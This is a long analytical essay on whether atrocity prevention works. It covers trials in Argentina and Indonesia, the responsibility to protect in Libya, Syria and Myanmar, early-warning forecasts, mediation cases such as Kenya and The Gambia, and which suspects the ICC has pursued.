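Argentina is the standard example of trials that worked. Its military government made thousands of people disappear between 1976 and 1983. President Raúl Alfonsín, who took office in December 1983, said the trials' purpose was "not mainly punishment, but prevention", as Sikkink and Kim report. The army resisted with several revolts from 1987. Dancy and colleagues count eight amnesties between 1983 and 1990. Congress annulled the main amnesty laws in 2003, and the supreme court struck them down in 2005. Courts then convicted more than a thousand people. The army has not seized power or carried out mass killings since 1983.

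But Argentina's army was already discredited when the trials began, because it had wrecked the economy and lost the Falklands war to Britain in 1982. Brazil's military rulers killed far fewer people than Argentina's, passed an amnesty in 1979 and almost entirely escaped trial, yet military rule has not returned there either. Brazil did come closer to a coup. In 2025 its supreme court convicted the former president Jair Bolsonaro and several senior officers of plotting to keep him in power after he lost the 2022 election.

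Indonesia never prosecuted the officers behind the massacres of 1965 and 1966. General Suharto, whose troops had led the killing, ruled until 1998. In 1975 his army invaded East Timor, where at least 100,000 people died from violence, hunger and disease during the occupation. When the Timorese voted for independence in 1999, the army and its militias killed more than a thousand people and burned much of the territory. A special court in Jakarta tried 18 people over that violence, but every conviction was eventually overturned.

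The contrast between Indonesia and Argentina fits the view that impunity leads to further atrocities, but the Suharto regime's long survival could explain both the lack of trials and the later killings. Argentina could hold trials because its generals had lost power, while Indonesia's had not. Even after Suharto fell, the army kept enough influence to protect its officers. Prabowo Subianto, a general whom the army dismissed in 1998 over the kidnapping of activists, became president in 2024 and declared Suharto a national hero the following year.

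Indonesia has nonetheless avoided killing on the scale of 1965 or East Timor for more than 25 years. It became a democracy, gave up East Timor and in 2005 made peace with separatist rebels in Aceh province, under an agreement that included an amnesty. In Papua, where another separatist conflict continues, soldiers have kept killing civilians and still rarely face trial.

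## Responsibility to protect in Libya, Syria and Myanmar

Governments adopted the responsibility to protect (R2P) in 2005, promising to help stop atrocities while they are happening, whereas trials and truth commissions begin once the killing is over. Since then the UN Security Council has only once authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government, in Libya in 2011. Russia and China vetoed much milder measures on Syria, and the Council passed no resolution on Myanmar until five years after the army had driven out most of the Rohingya.

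### From the 2001 commission to the 2005 text

After the Kosovo war, Kofi Annan asked the General Assembly how states should respond "to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica" if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada then set up the twelve-member International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, led by the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. The commission's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) sets out when outsiders may use force. Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing must be under way or imminent. The intervening states must mainly want to end the suffering, have good reason to think peaceful means would fail, use no more force than they need, and have a reasonable chance of success.

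The commissioners wanted the Security Council to approve any intervention. They proposed that its five permanent members give up the veto in such cases unless their own vital interests were involved. If the Council failed to act, the General Assembly could take up the matter, or a regional organisation could intervene and seek approval afterwards. Negotiators dropped most of these proposals before the 2005 World Summit.

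| | Commission, 2001 | Draft of 5 August 2005 | Final text, September 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for using force | A threshold of harm and four further tests | Peaceful means inadequate, state "unwilling or unable" | Peaceful means inadequate, state "manifestly failing" |
| Veto | Permanent members should agree to limit it | Permanent members invited not to use it | Not mentioned |
| Peaceful help from other states | A responsibility | An obligation | A responsibility |
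| Collective action through the Council | A responsibility | A "shared responsibility" | States are "prepared" to act, case by case |
| If the Council fails to act | General Assembly or regional organisations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The draft that the United Nations (2005) circulated in August had already dropped the commission's detailed tests but kept the appeal about the veto. On 30 August the US Mission to the United Nations (2005) wrote to other delegations that no state or UN body had "an obligation to intervene under international law". It suggested that governments say they "stand ready" to act, and the final paragraphs, in the United Nations' *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, are close to that suggestion. The United States had asked for wording that left room for military action without the Council's approval where states could also claim self-defence, but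 the final text mentions only action through the Council.

Governments had not agreed to "an obligation to intervene", although PBS (2005) repeated a Reuters report shortly before the summit that they had. The General Assembly can't normally bind states anyway. In Opinio Juris' *R2P in the UN 2005 Reform Summit Document* (2009), a law professor could not see how the paragraphs improved on the existing legal position. The Genocide Convention does give states a legal duty to prevent genocide, but that duty doesn't entitle them to invade.

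In 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon divided the commitment into three pillars. The first is each state's duty to protect its population, and the second is the duty of other states to help it do so. The third is a timely and decisive response when a state manifestly fails to protect its population, which can mean mediation, sanctions or, if the Security Council authorizes it, force.

### Libya: from Benghazi to the fall of Gaddafi

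Protests against Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler since 1969, began in the eastern city of Benghazi in mid-February 2011. His forces fired on the crowds, and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court later estimated that they had killed 500 to 700 civilians that month. Within days the protests had become an armed revolt that controlled the east. On 22 February Gaddafi promised on television to hunt down his opponents house by house. Four days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo and sanctions and referred Libya to the court.

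None of this stopped Gaddafi, whose army retook several towns in early March and advanced on Benghazi, a city of about 700,000. On 12 March the Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone. On 17 March Gaddafi announced that his troops would come that night and show no mercy to anyone who resisted, although he offered to spare those who laid down their arms.

On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation. French aircraft hit a column of Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi on 19 March, American and British forces struck Libya's air defences, and NATO soon took command.

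The immediate danger to Benghazi was over within days, but the bombing continued for seven months. In April Gaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, which the rebels rejected because it left him in power. Days later Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that NATO had to keep operating as long as Gaddafi ruled. France and Qatar armed the rebels. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck Gaddafi's convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

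The three leaders could argue that protecting civilians for good meant removing Gaddafi, who could otherwise have resumed killing as soon as the aircraft left. But they never tested whether a ceasefire would hold. The 2001 commission had written that the aim of such an operation should be "protection of a population, not defeat of a state". Governments left that principle out of the 2005 text, so nobody could hold NATO to it. In November 2011 Brazil proposed rules called "responsibility while protecting", which would have restored several of the commission's tests and added monitoring by the Council. Leffler (2025) writes in *The Responsibility to Protect 20 years on* that the proposal soon became a tool for criticising any Western initiative under R2P.

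### How many people the intervention saved or cost

Obama said Benghazi could have suffered a massacre that would have stained the conscience of the world. His adviser Dennis Ross reportedly told foreign policy experts that up to 100,000 people might have died.

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2013 that NATO's intervention had raised the death toll. By his estimate, the war had killed about 1,000 people, including soldiers and rebels, when NATO intervened, and Gaddafi was about to win. NATO's help let the rebels fight on, and at least 7,000 more people died. He also doubted that Gaddafi had planned a massacre, because government forces had not carried one out in the towns they had already retaken. In Misrata, a city of 400,000, Human Rights Watch counted 257 dead in about seven weeks of fighting. Only about 3% of the wounded were women or children, which Kuperman took as a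 sign that the army was aiming at fighters.

The casualty figures from Misrata are limited evidence about the risk of a massacre. Nearly all the dead at Srebrenica were men and boys, so a low share of women among the casualties does not rule one out. The rebels still held much of Misrata, and the greatest danger to civilians often comes after a city falls. Gaddafi's guards had killed some 1,200 inmates at Tripoli's Abu Salim prison in 1996. But nobody has produced evidence for a figure near 100,000, and a British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the evidence did not support the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi.

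By Kuperman's figures, the intervention saved lives only if more than 7,000 people, or 1% of Benghazi's population, would otherwise have died. A toll that high was conceivable, since more people died at Srebrenica, which was much smaller, but it far exceeds the number Gaddafi's troops had killed in any town they had recaptured. Counting later deaths raises the threshold. Libya's militias began a second civil war in 2014, and fighters returning from Libya with looted weapons helped start a rebellion in Mali in 2012.

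Most of the 7,000 died long after the column outside Benghazi had turned back. Kuperman's case is therefore stronger against the campaign to overthrow Gaddafi than against the strikes of the first few days. It isn't decisive against the campaign either, because if NATO had stopped in late March, Libya might have been left with a long war between east and west.

### Syria: eighteen vetoes

Syrian security forces began shooting protesters in March 2011, the month the bombing of Libya started. By early October the UN's human rights office had counted about 2,900 deaths. European members of the Council then proposed a resolution that condemned the repression and warned of possible further measures, but did not impose sanctions or authorize force. Russia and China vetoed it, and Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya.

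By July 2023 Russia had vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria, ten of them together with China. The vetoed drafts included measures to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, extend an inquiry into chemical attacks and keep border crossings open for aid. The UN estimates that about 307,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the war, and counts that include fighters exceed half a million. The war's main phase ended in December 2024, when rebels took Damascus and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow.

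One explanation is that NATO's conduct in Libya destroyed the trust that R2P needed. Leffler writes that Russia and China came to regret not vetoing Resolution 1973, and *The Responsibility to Protect at 20* (Evans 2024) dates the breakdown of consensus in the Council to 2011. A rival explanation is that Russia would have protected Assad anyway. Syria had been a client of Moscow since Soviet times. It bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval base at Tartus, while Gaddafi had few allies left, even among Arab governments.

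The votes of states with less at stake in Syria help to separate the two.

| Resolution | Brazil | India | South Africa | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force in Libya, March 2011 | Abstained | Abstained | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Condemning Syria, October 2011 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Veto | Veto |
| Arab League plan for Syria, February 2012 | Not a member | For | For | Veto | Veto |
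| Threat of sanctions on Syria, July 2012 | Not a member | For | Abstained | Veto | Veto |

Brazil, India and South Africa all abstained on the Security Council's draft resolution on Syria in October 2011, when anger over Libya was fresh. Four months later, India and South Africa supported a plan for Assad to hand over power to his deputy. Russia did not change its position, even on aid deliveries that could hardly have led to an invasion, and from September 2015 its aircraft bombed Assad's enemies. Russia and China had also vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before the Libya intervention. That intervention probably lost Western governments some votes on Syria in the first months and gave Moscow a respectable argument, but Russia's interests are enough to explain its vetoes on Syria.

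Even without vetoes, the Security Council might not have sent troops to Syria. After a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the British parliament voted against air strikes, and Obama put American strikes on hold while he waited for Congress. Russia and the United States then negotiated the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons, and the Council unanimously endorsed their agreement. In July 2014 the Council also let UN aid convoys cross into Syria without the government's consent. These measures helped many people, though Assad's forces later used chemical weapons again.

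### Myanmar: years of warning

The Council's failure over the Rohingya came despite years of warnings. Violence in Rakhine State in 2012 forced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, into camps. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch accused local officials and security forces of ethnic cleansing. Staff of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum visited Rakhine in 2015 and warned of a serious risk of genocide. In February 2017, after the army's first large operation in northern Rakhine, the UN human rights office reported that troops had very likely committed crimes against humanity.

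The Council discussed that operation behind closed doors in March 2017, but China, with Russian support, blocked even a short press statement. The far larger attacks began that August. On 2 September Secretary-General António Guterres took the unusual step of writing to the Council to urge action. More than 600,000 people had fled by the time the Council agreed on a formal statement on 6 November. Britain and France had wanted a resolution but settled for the statement, which China could accept. In it the Council reminded Myanmar's government of its primary responsibility to protect its population, but imposed no penalty.

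UN Security Council ambassadors visited the Rohingya refugee camps in 2018. The Council adopted its first resolution on Myanmar in December 2022, nearly two years after the coup, with China, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded an end to the violence and the release of political prisoners, but did not impose an arms embargo or refer the situation to the International Criminal Court.

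IPS's *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation* (2025) attributes the inaction in both Syria and Myanmar to vetoes. However, nobody cast a veto on Myanmar in 2017, because diplomats expected one and never put a resolution to the vote. Counting vetoes therefore understates how often the power to veto decides the outcome.

Besides China, the UN's own divisions were an obstacle. In 2019 Gert Rosenthal, a Guatemalan diplomat whom Guterres had asked to review the UN's conduct, described a systemic failure. Some UN officials had wanted to condemn the abuses publicly, while others preferred quiet cooperation with a government that seemed to be moving towards democracy, and the organisation never settled on one strategy. Western governments had also invested heavily in that transition. Officials and diplomats could use R2P to describe the danger, but it did not give them a strong enough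 reason to risk their relations with Myanmar's new leaders.

### Whether the norm changed what states do

Defenders and critics of R2P agree about most of these events but disagree about whether R2P works as a norm, a shared expectation that affects what governments do even when nobody can enforce it.

Evans judges R2P by four benchmarks and claims real progress on three. He says that governments accept R2P far more widely than they ever accepted "humanitarian intervention", that the UN has new bodies for monitoring and collecting evidence, and that diplomats have prevented violence from recurring in places such as Kenya and The Gambia. On the fourth, responding to atrocities already under way, he calls the record "work in progress" at best, and counts Libya as a success only at the start, in Benghazi. The political scientist Alex Bellamy has made a similar case at book length. He argues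 that governments, which once disputed whether mass atrocities were their concern, now expect the UN to respond and mostly disagree about how. On this view, R2P works mainly through mediation, inquiries and peacekeeping mandates, which attract less attention than bombing.

The political scientist Aidan Hehir reaches the opposite conclusion in 360info's *A new UN doctrine was supposed prevent genocide and other atrocity crimes*. He argues that the permanent members protected their allies before 2005 and have done so since, with Russia protecting Syria, China protecting Myanmar and the United States protecting Israel. He sees little evidence that R2P influenced the decision to intervene in Libya. In his view, governments endorse R2P because they can break the promise without real consequences.

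The wording of the Libya resolutions supports Hehir, since both mention the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their people but no responsibility of other states. Bellamy's side can cite the Council's references to R2P in dozens of later resolutions as proof that the norm survived the Libya intervention, but these too mostly remind the government concerned of its own duties. The new investigative bodies are better evidence for Evans. The UN Human Rights Council appointed investigators for both Syria and Myanmar when the Security Council was deadlocked. Myanmar refused to let them in, so they interviewed refugees in Bangladesh and elsewhere, and their reports later helped to prove genocide at the International Court of Justice. However, the UN was already investigating atrocities in Yugoslavia in 1992, long before anyone had coined the phrase "responsibility to protect".

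UN Secretary-General António Guterres found that atrocity crimes had increased since 2005 and that violence against civilians was at its highest since 2015, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General's 2025 Report on R2P* (2025). The number of forcibly displaced people rose from 37 million in 2005 to 123 million in October 2024. More than a dozen states had created national bodies to prevent atrocities. Guterres called R2P "an unfulfilled promise" when he presented the report in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025). The increase in atrocity crimes alone does not show whether R2P helped. The displacement figure is also an imprecise measure of atrocities, since it includes people who fled ordinary fighting and many who fled years ago.

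The Council's failure to act in Syria and Myanmar refutes the claim that R2P reliably makes it act, but three cases provide very little evidence about a modest effect. Suppose the Council would use force in 10% of such crises without R2P and 20% with it. The chance of its using force in exactly one of three crises is then 24% without R2P and 38% with it, so the actual record fits a doubling only slightly better than no effect. The cases are also a biased sample. People study Libya, Syria and Myanmar because the violence there became enormous, and a crisis that envoys settled early would not have been included.

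Studying a single decision closely could be more informative than compiling a longer list of cases. For Libya, the useful evidence would be private records showing that a government changed its vote because of the 2005 commitment. Public evidence points mostly to other causes, above all the Arab League's request, which made a veto awkward and won over doubters in Washington. The Council had also authorised force on humanitarian grounds before R2P existed, in Somalia in 1992. Libya was the first case in which it did so against the wishes of a functioning government, and it remains the only one.

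### How governments have invoked R2P in 2026

In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, an essay in The New York Times linked the war to R2P. Iran's government had killed protesters in January, and Amnesty International's estimates of the death toll ranged from 5,000 to 20,000 or more. But The Jakarta Post's *The responsibility to protect and the war against Iran* (2026) points out that the Trump administration mainly claimed self-defence and did not justify its strikes as protection for Iranians. Evans notes that Russia, by contrast, had cited R2P for its early attacks on Georgia and Ukraine. Whether governments invoke R2P has therefore not reliably depended on whether they had a plausible case.

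At the UN, governments now talk about R2P mostly as a domestic duty. The Secretary-General's latest report, *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), lists as its first lesson from two decades that the responsibility "begins at home". It recommends that states look for atrocity risks in ordinary public policy, in peacetime as well as in war. This domestic duty is the part of R2P that threatens governments least, which helps explain why support for it is so broad.

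The General Assembly debated that report on 6 July. Fifty states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). Twenty speakers complained of double standards and referred to Gaza in particular. But very few named any crisis, and the crises they named were in Gaza and the wider Middle East, Sudan and Ukraine.

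Mexico, speaking also for France, urged countries to join an initiative under which permanent members would voluntarily hold back the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The initiative has 118 supporters, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. Diplomats cut a comparable proposal from the summit text in 2005. France is the only permanent member that supports the initiative. Britain has signed only a similar code of conduct for Council members, and Russia, China and the United States have accepted neither.

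Cuba's delegate objected that nobody had clearly defined when R2P applies or who decides, a gap the commission had tried to fill in 2001. Rwanda's delegate said political considerations too often shield those responsible for atrocities. His government had backed the M23 when it captured Goma eighteen months earlier. Myanmar's delegate, who opposes the generals now in power, asked the Security Council for a binding resolution under Chapter VII. He said more than 8,000 people had died since the coup.

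## Crises where prevention is said to have worked

Defenders of diplomacy point to crises that stayed small, especially Kenya in 2008 and The Gambia in 2017. António Guterres counted both as mediation successes in his 2025 report on R2P, according to IPS. Outsiders clearly changed the course of events in both countries and probably helped in Macedonia in the 1990s. It is much less certain that any of the three was heading for a mass atrocity.

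### How often killing follows a warning

Outsiders deserve credit for preventing violence only if it was likely without them, and forecasts give a rough idea of how likely it was. Researchers at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which ranks countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing. The project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 noncombatants in a country within twelve months because they belong to a particular group.

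The researchers look for features that countries shared in the year or two before past mass killings began. These include a large population, high infant mortality, recent coup attempts, battle deaths and limits on free speech. Their statistical model then identifies the countries that most resemble those earlier cases. The 2025–26 edition covers 168 countries and puts India fourth, with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. That forecast covers two years, so if the risk is the same in both,

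yearly risk = 1 − √(1 − 0.075) ≈ 3.8%

One or two countries a year have typically had a new mass killing, which makes the average country's yearly risk about 1%.

The project counts the top 30 countries as high risk. If each of them had a 4% risk every year without prevention, there would be an average of 1.2 new mass killings a year. (The real average is probably lower, since India is near the top of the list and is already below 4%.) If diplomats halved the risk everywhere, the average would be 0.6. Either way, about 29 of the 30 countries would have none in a typical year. Any one country would have a 98% chance of avoiding a new mass killing that year with this prevention and a 96% chance without it, so a calm year after a warning is almost no evidence that prevention worked. The difference would show only over a longer period, such as ten years, when there would be about twelve mass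 killings without prevention and six with it. The chance of six or fewer without prevention would be less than 5%.

The model is trained on a past in which mediators and peacekeepers sometimes intervened, so its forecasts already reflect the usual amount of outside help and don't estimate the risk without prevention. A warning that leads governments to prevent a massacre will also look like a false alarm afterwards, but this has probably been rare. Lawrence Woocher, the museum's research director, wrote that even in places such as Myanmar and Ethiopia, warnings "have simply not prompted enough early action".

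A country's risk rises well above its yearly average once a crisis begins, and the model uses year-old data. So the danger in a particular crisis has to be judged from what armed men and politicians were doing at the time.

### Macedonia in the 1990s

Macedonia left Yugoslavia peacefully in 1991, while Croatia was at war. More than a fifth of Macedonia's people were ethnic Albanians, many of whom had boycotted the independence referendum. President Kiro Gligorov asked for UN troops, who arrived in January 1993. Peace Magazine's *Preventive Action in Macedonia* calls the deployment the first solely preventive mission in UN history, and lists fears that the war in Bosnia would spread, unrest in Kosovo would grow and tensions between Albanians and Macedonians would worsen.

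About 1,000 soldiers, including several hundred Americans, watched the borders with Serbia and Albania. When Yugoslav troops occupied a hill on the disputed border in 1994, the UN commander persuaded both sides to withdraw. Max van der Stoel, a European envoy for national minorities, made eleven fact-finding visits, according to the Better Evidence Project. He recommended Albanian-language education and fairer representation in state institutions, and helped to mediate the domestic dispute between the government and Albanian leaders.

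Macedonia stayed at peace throughout the mission, but Serbia may never have intended to attack. The Yugoslav army had left Macedonia by spring 1992, months before the peacekeepers came. Few Serbs lived there, Serbia was busy with other wars, and smugglers used Macedonian roads to evade the sanctions on Yugoslavia. Macedonian politicians also brought Albanian parties into governing coalitions.

China vetoed the mission's renewal in February 1999, after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, and Albanian rebels began fighting the government two years later. The peacekeepers' departure may have made the rebellion more likely, but the intervening Kosovo war had also left weapons and experienced fighters just across the border. The mission probably helped to keep border incidents small, and van der Stoel may have helped to keep Albanian politicians in parliament. The case that they prevented a mass atrocity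 is weak, because there is little sign that anyone was preparing one.

### Kenya in 2008

The danger in Kenya was plain because people were already being killed for their ethnicity. On 30 December 2007 officials declared that President Mwai Kibaki had beaten Raila Odinga, after a count that observers did not trust. Two days later a mob burned a church near Eldoret where families from Kibaki's Kikuyu community were sheltering, and about 30 people died. Kikuyu gangs took revenge in the towns of Nakuru and Naivasha in late January. Police also shot hundreds of people.

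Desmond Tutu and the president of Ghana had already tried to mediate before Kofi Annan arrived on 22 January to lead talks for the African Union. Annan insisted that all other mediation go through his team. The United States and European governments backed him by threatening travel bans and aid cuts. On 28 February, Kibaki and Odinga signed a deal that kept Kibaki as president, made Odinga prime minister and divided the cabinet between their parties.

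Most of the roughly 1,100 deaths came before the agreement, and the violence had subsided by the time the two men signed it. Hundreds of thousands of people had fled mixed areas, which left fewer targets, and business leaders were pressing for a settlement. The army had not split along ethnic lines. These are reasons to think Kenya might have avoided a wider slaughter without Annan.

They do not explain how the dispute over the presidency would have ended. The International Crisis Group, a research organisation, reported that February that armed groups on both sides were still mobilising. The killing did not resume after the deal, and the ICC's Kenyan cases cannot explain this because they came later. Of the claimed successes, Kenya offers the best evidence that mediation saved lives, though nobody can say how many. The success also came late, when the death toll was already close to the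 Early Warning Project's threshold for a mass killing.

### The Gambia in 2017

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994. In June 2016 the UN's adviser on genocide prevention condemned him for publicly threatening the Mandinka, the country's largest ethnic group. Jammeh lost the election that December to Adama Barrow and conceded, but rejected the result a week later. Days before he did so, an opposition leader had told *The Guardian* that Jammeh would be prosecuted within a year.

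The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent several presidents to persuade Jammeh to leave, then assembled a force that it said had 7,000 troops, mostly from Senegal. On 19 January 2017, Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, the UN Security Council endorsed ECOWAS's efforts, and troops crossed the border. They paused while the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania made a last attempt at talks. Jammeh flew into exile in Equatorial Guinea on 21 January.

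ECOWAS deserves most of the credit for removing Yahya Jammeh. Gambians had voted him out, his ministers were resigning and his army chief had said that soldiers would not fight, but he did not leave until ECOWAS troops came. The army's refusal to fight and the offer of exile made it possible to remove him without a battle. The exile offer's role fits the argument that leaders give up power more readily when they have somewhere safe to go.

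It is harder to credit ECOWAS with preventing a mass atrocity. A national truth commission later attributed about 250 deaths to Jammeh's government over 22 years, and he was not fighting a war and had no militia large enough to terrorise the country. Although some 45,000 people had fled to Senegal because they feared violence, the more likely dangers were a short battle or several more years of repression. The Gambia is also tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal. When ECOWAS threatened to use force after the 2023 coup in Niger, a far larger country, it did not invade and the generals stayed in power.

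### Burundi in 2020

More than 1,000 people died in Burundi after President Pierre Nkurunziza sought a third term in 2015, and about 400,000 fled. In 2019 a UN commission of inquiry warned of the risk of atrocities around the next election. *Strengthening the safety net* (2025), by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, claims that the commission's report "played a critical role deterring large-scale violence on voting day" in May 2020. The Centre campaigns for such inquiries, and its paper gives no evidence about what Burundi's leaders were thinking.

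The government's behaviour does not suggest much fear of scrutiny. It had closed the UN human rights office in 2019, and it expelled the World Health Organization's representative a week before the vote. Nkurunziza was not standing again, which removed the cause of the 2015 protests. His party's candidate won easily, and the main opposition candidate challenged the result in court. The Centre itself says the government continued policies amounting to crimes against humanity, so the inquiry influenced at most the timing of the violence.

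The Centre's other example is Venezuela, where killings by state agents fell by more than half in 2021, after a UN mission reported on them. The Venezuelan Observatory of Violence had already recorded declines in police killings in the two previous years, so the report cannot have started the trend.

### Leaders who held back

Some countries avoid genocide because their own leaders do not want one. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), the political scientist Scott Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan with Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal. All five had armed conflicts in which the government could have treated an ethnic or regional group as its enemy, but only the governments of Rwanda and Sudan committed genocide.

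Straus attributes much of the difference to what he calls founding narratives, leaders' accounts of whom the country belongs to. After Rwanda's revolution of 1959, politicians said the state belonged to the Hutu majority. When a mainly Tutsi rebel army invaded in 1990, extremists could present all Tutsi as a threat to the nation. Ivory Coast's first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, had promoted the idea that the country was a home for many peoples, including immigrants who worked on its cocoa farms. After war broke out there in 2002, politicians and militias spread hatred of northerners and immigrants and killed many of them, but the government never adopted a policy of destroying them. In Mali in the 1990s, President Alpha Oumar Konaré made peace with Tuareg rebels while a militia was calling for the Tuareg to be driven out.

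If Straus is right, an outsider who mediated in one of these countries could easily take credit for restraint that already existed. Outside help may still have mattered, and Straus does not claim that narratives explain everything. French and UN troops stood between the two sides in Ivory Coast, and Butcher and colleagues suggest that the violence there in 2011 may have been a genocide stopped early. Five countries are too few to separate the effects of a narrative from those of trade, military weakness or foreign pressure. A narrative is also easier to identify once the outcome is known. Mali's inclusive tradition did not prevent its soldiers from massacring villagers at Moura in 2022, and the country is now 17th on the Early Warning Project's list.

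Nigeria is an older example of domestic restraint. During the war over the breakaway region of Biafra, some federal generals made openly genocidal statements, and many people expected a massacre if the army won. The army won in January 1970, and the killing stopped. *How Mass Atrocities End* (De Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic, 2012) points out that members of the government had never agreed on its aims. Some wanted to punish the secessionists, while others wanted only to reunite the country, and the second group prevailed. If a UN envoy had been in Lagos that month, the outcome might now be widely credited to international prevention.

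### How mass killing has ended

De Waal and his colleagues object to the idea that attacks on civilians will escalate to genocide unless outsiders intervene. They think the Holocaust and Rwanda have shaped this view too strongly. In both, the rulers wanted to exterminate a people even if it meant losing a war, and the killing stopped only when somebody overthrew them. More often, leaders kill for a limited purpose and stop when they achieve it or when the killing does them more harm than good. Guatemala's army ended its worst massacres of the Maya in 1983 once it had the survivors under control. In Sudan's Nuba Mountains, the 1992 campaign faltered because rebels resisted, the army was exhausted and officers disagreed with party extremists about how far to go.

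In 16 of the 43 atrocities Conley and Hazlett studied, the perpetrators kept power but switched to a strategy that no longer relied on mass killing. Such endings have become more common in recent decades, while fewer atrocities now end because the perpetrators have achieved their aims. Armed foreign intervention was the main cause of the ending in only four cases, three of which involved a change of regime. No ending was due to a neutral peacekeeping mission.

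This finding is weaker evidence against peacekeeping than it sounds, because the data include only atrocities that killed at least 50,000 civilians and so omit any mission that kept deaths below that number. It suggests that once killing has reached this scale, a neutral force is unlikely to end it. Outsiders may have more influence on leaders who are already reconsidering. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, which summarises the study, recommends imposing greater consequences for atrocities, strengthening moderates and supporting mediation.

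Burundi after 1993 shows how hard it is to divide the credit for a decline in violence. The World Peace Foundation's briefing *How Mass Atrocities End* attributes the decline there to moderate leaders, a military stalemate, the example of Rwanda's genocide and international pressure. It also notes that a ceasefire and a small group of African Union monitors helped to reduce violence in Darfur, but that violence did not decline further when a much larger UN force arrived.

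### The research on each tool

The broadest review of the evidence comes from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which collected 378 reports from 1990 to 2020 and another 78 from the next two years (*Tools for Atrocity Prevention Methodology Overview*, 2024). It found mixed results for every prevention tool. Few of the reports looked at mass atrocities directly, and most studied related outcomes, such as civil war or human rights abuses, as the museum's pages on *Mediation*, *Peace Operations*, *Naming and shaming* and *Targeted sanctions* show.

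| Tool | Reports reviewed | Reports on mass atrocities |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 138 | 7 |
| Peace operations | 129 | 9 |
| Naming and shaming | 23 | 2 |
| Targeted sanctions | 19 | 5 |

Naming and shaming, the tool said to have worked in Burundi, has the thinnest evidence of the four. The evidence for peacekeeping is better. The museum's Daniel Solomon writes in *How Peace Operations Can Help Prevent Genocide and Mass Atrocities* that 156 studies generally suggest peacekeeping reduces violence on average. It is less clear that mandates to protect civilians help. Four studies linked them to better results, while three found worse, mixed or no effects.

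The museum combined the reports using a modified form of vote counting, in which a conclusion is stronger when more studies support it and fewer contradict it. This method shows the direction of most findings, but not how many lives a tool saves. Nearly all the studies are observational, so if ten of them shared the same selection effect, the method would count the same error ten times. In *Distilling the Atrocity Prevention Literature*, Solomon reports surprisingly little research on whether tools work differently against governments than against armed groups, or in war than in peace.

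The review does not test the claims about Macedonia, Kenya or The Gambia, because it excluded studies of the overall response to a particular crisis. It does identify conditions that tend to accompany successful mediation, including strong leverage, international support, no competing mediators, low-intensity conflict and a stalemate between the parties. Annan had the first three in Kenya, and by February neither Kibaki nor Odinga could govern without the other. But a stalemate and limited fighting also make leaders more likely to settle without a mediator, so some of mediation's apparent success arises because mediators are invited into conflicts that were already easier to settle.

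## Great powers and the governments they protect

No great power supported the leaders who backed down in Kenya and The Gambia. Governments with a powerful ally have mostly escaped foreign courts, UN sanctions and military intervention, however many people they killed. By the end of 2025 the ICC had convicted nine people of atrocity crimes, all of them members of rebel groups or militias.

### Who has faced the ICC

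The table covers everyone for whom ICC judges had issued a public warrant or summons over atrocity crimes by the end of 2025. It leaves out people accused only of interfering with witnesses.

| Place of the crimes | Suspects | Who they were | Backing when the court acted | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 5 | Rebels | No major power | 1 |
| Congo | 6 | Rebel and militia leaders | Rwanda or Uganda, for some | 3 |
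| Central African Republic | 6 | Rebel and militia leaders | No major power | 2 |
| Darfur | 7 | Al-Bashir, two ministers, a militia leader, rebels | China and Russia sold Sudan arms but did not veto the referral | 1 |
| Kenya | 6 | Politicians, officials, a broadcaster | African Union | 0 |
| Libya | 14 | Gaddafi's circle, later militia commanders | Almost none for Gaddafi | 0 |
| Ivory Coast | 3 | Gbagbo, his wife, an ally | None, and French troops had helped to defeat him | 0 |
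| Mali | 3 | Jihadists | None | 2 |
| Georgia | 3 | Officials of breakaway South Ossetia | Russia | 0 |
| Ukraine | 6 | Putin, other officials, commanders | Russia itself | 0 |
| Gaza and Israel | 3 | Two Israeli leaders, a Hamas commander | United States for Israel, Iran for Hamas | 0 |
| Afghanistan | 2 | Taliban leaders | No firm ally | 0 |
| Philippines | 1 | Duterte | None after Marcos turned on him | 0 |

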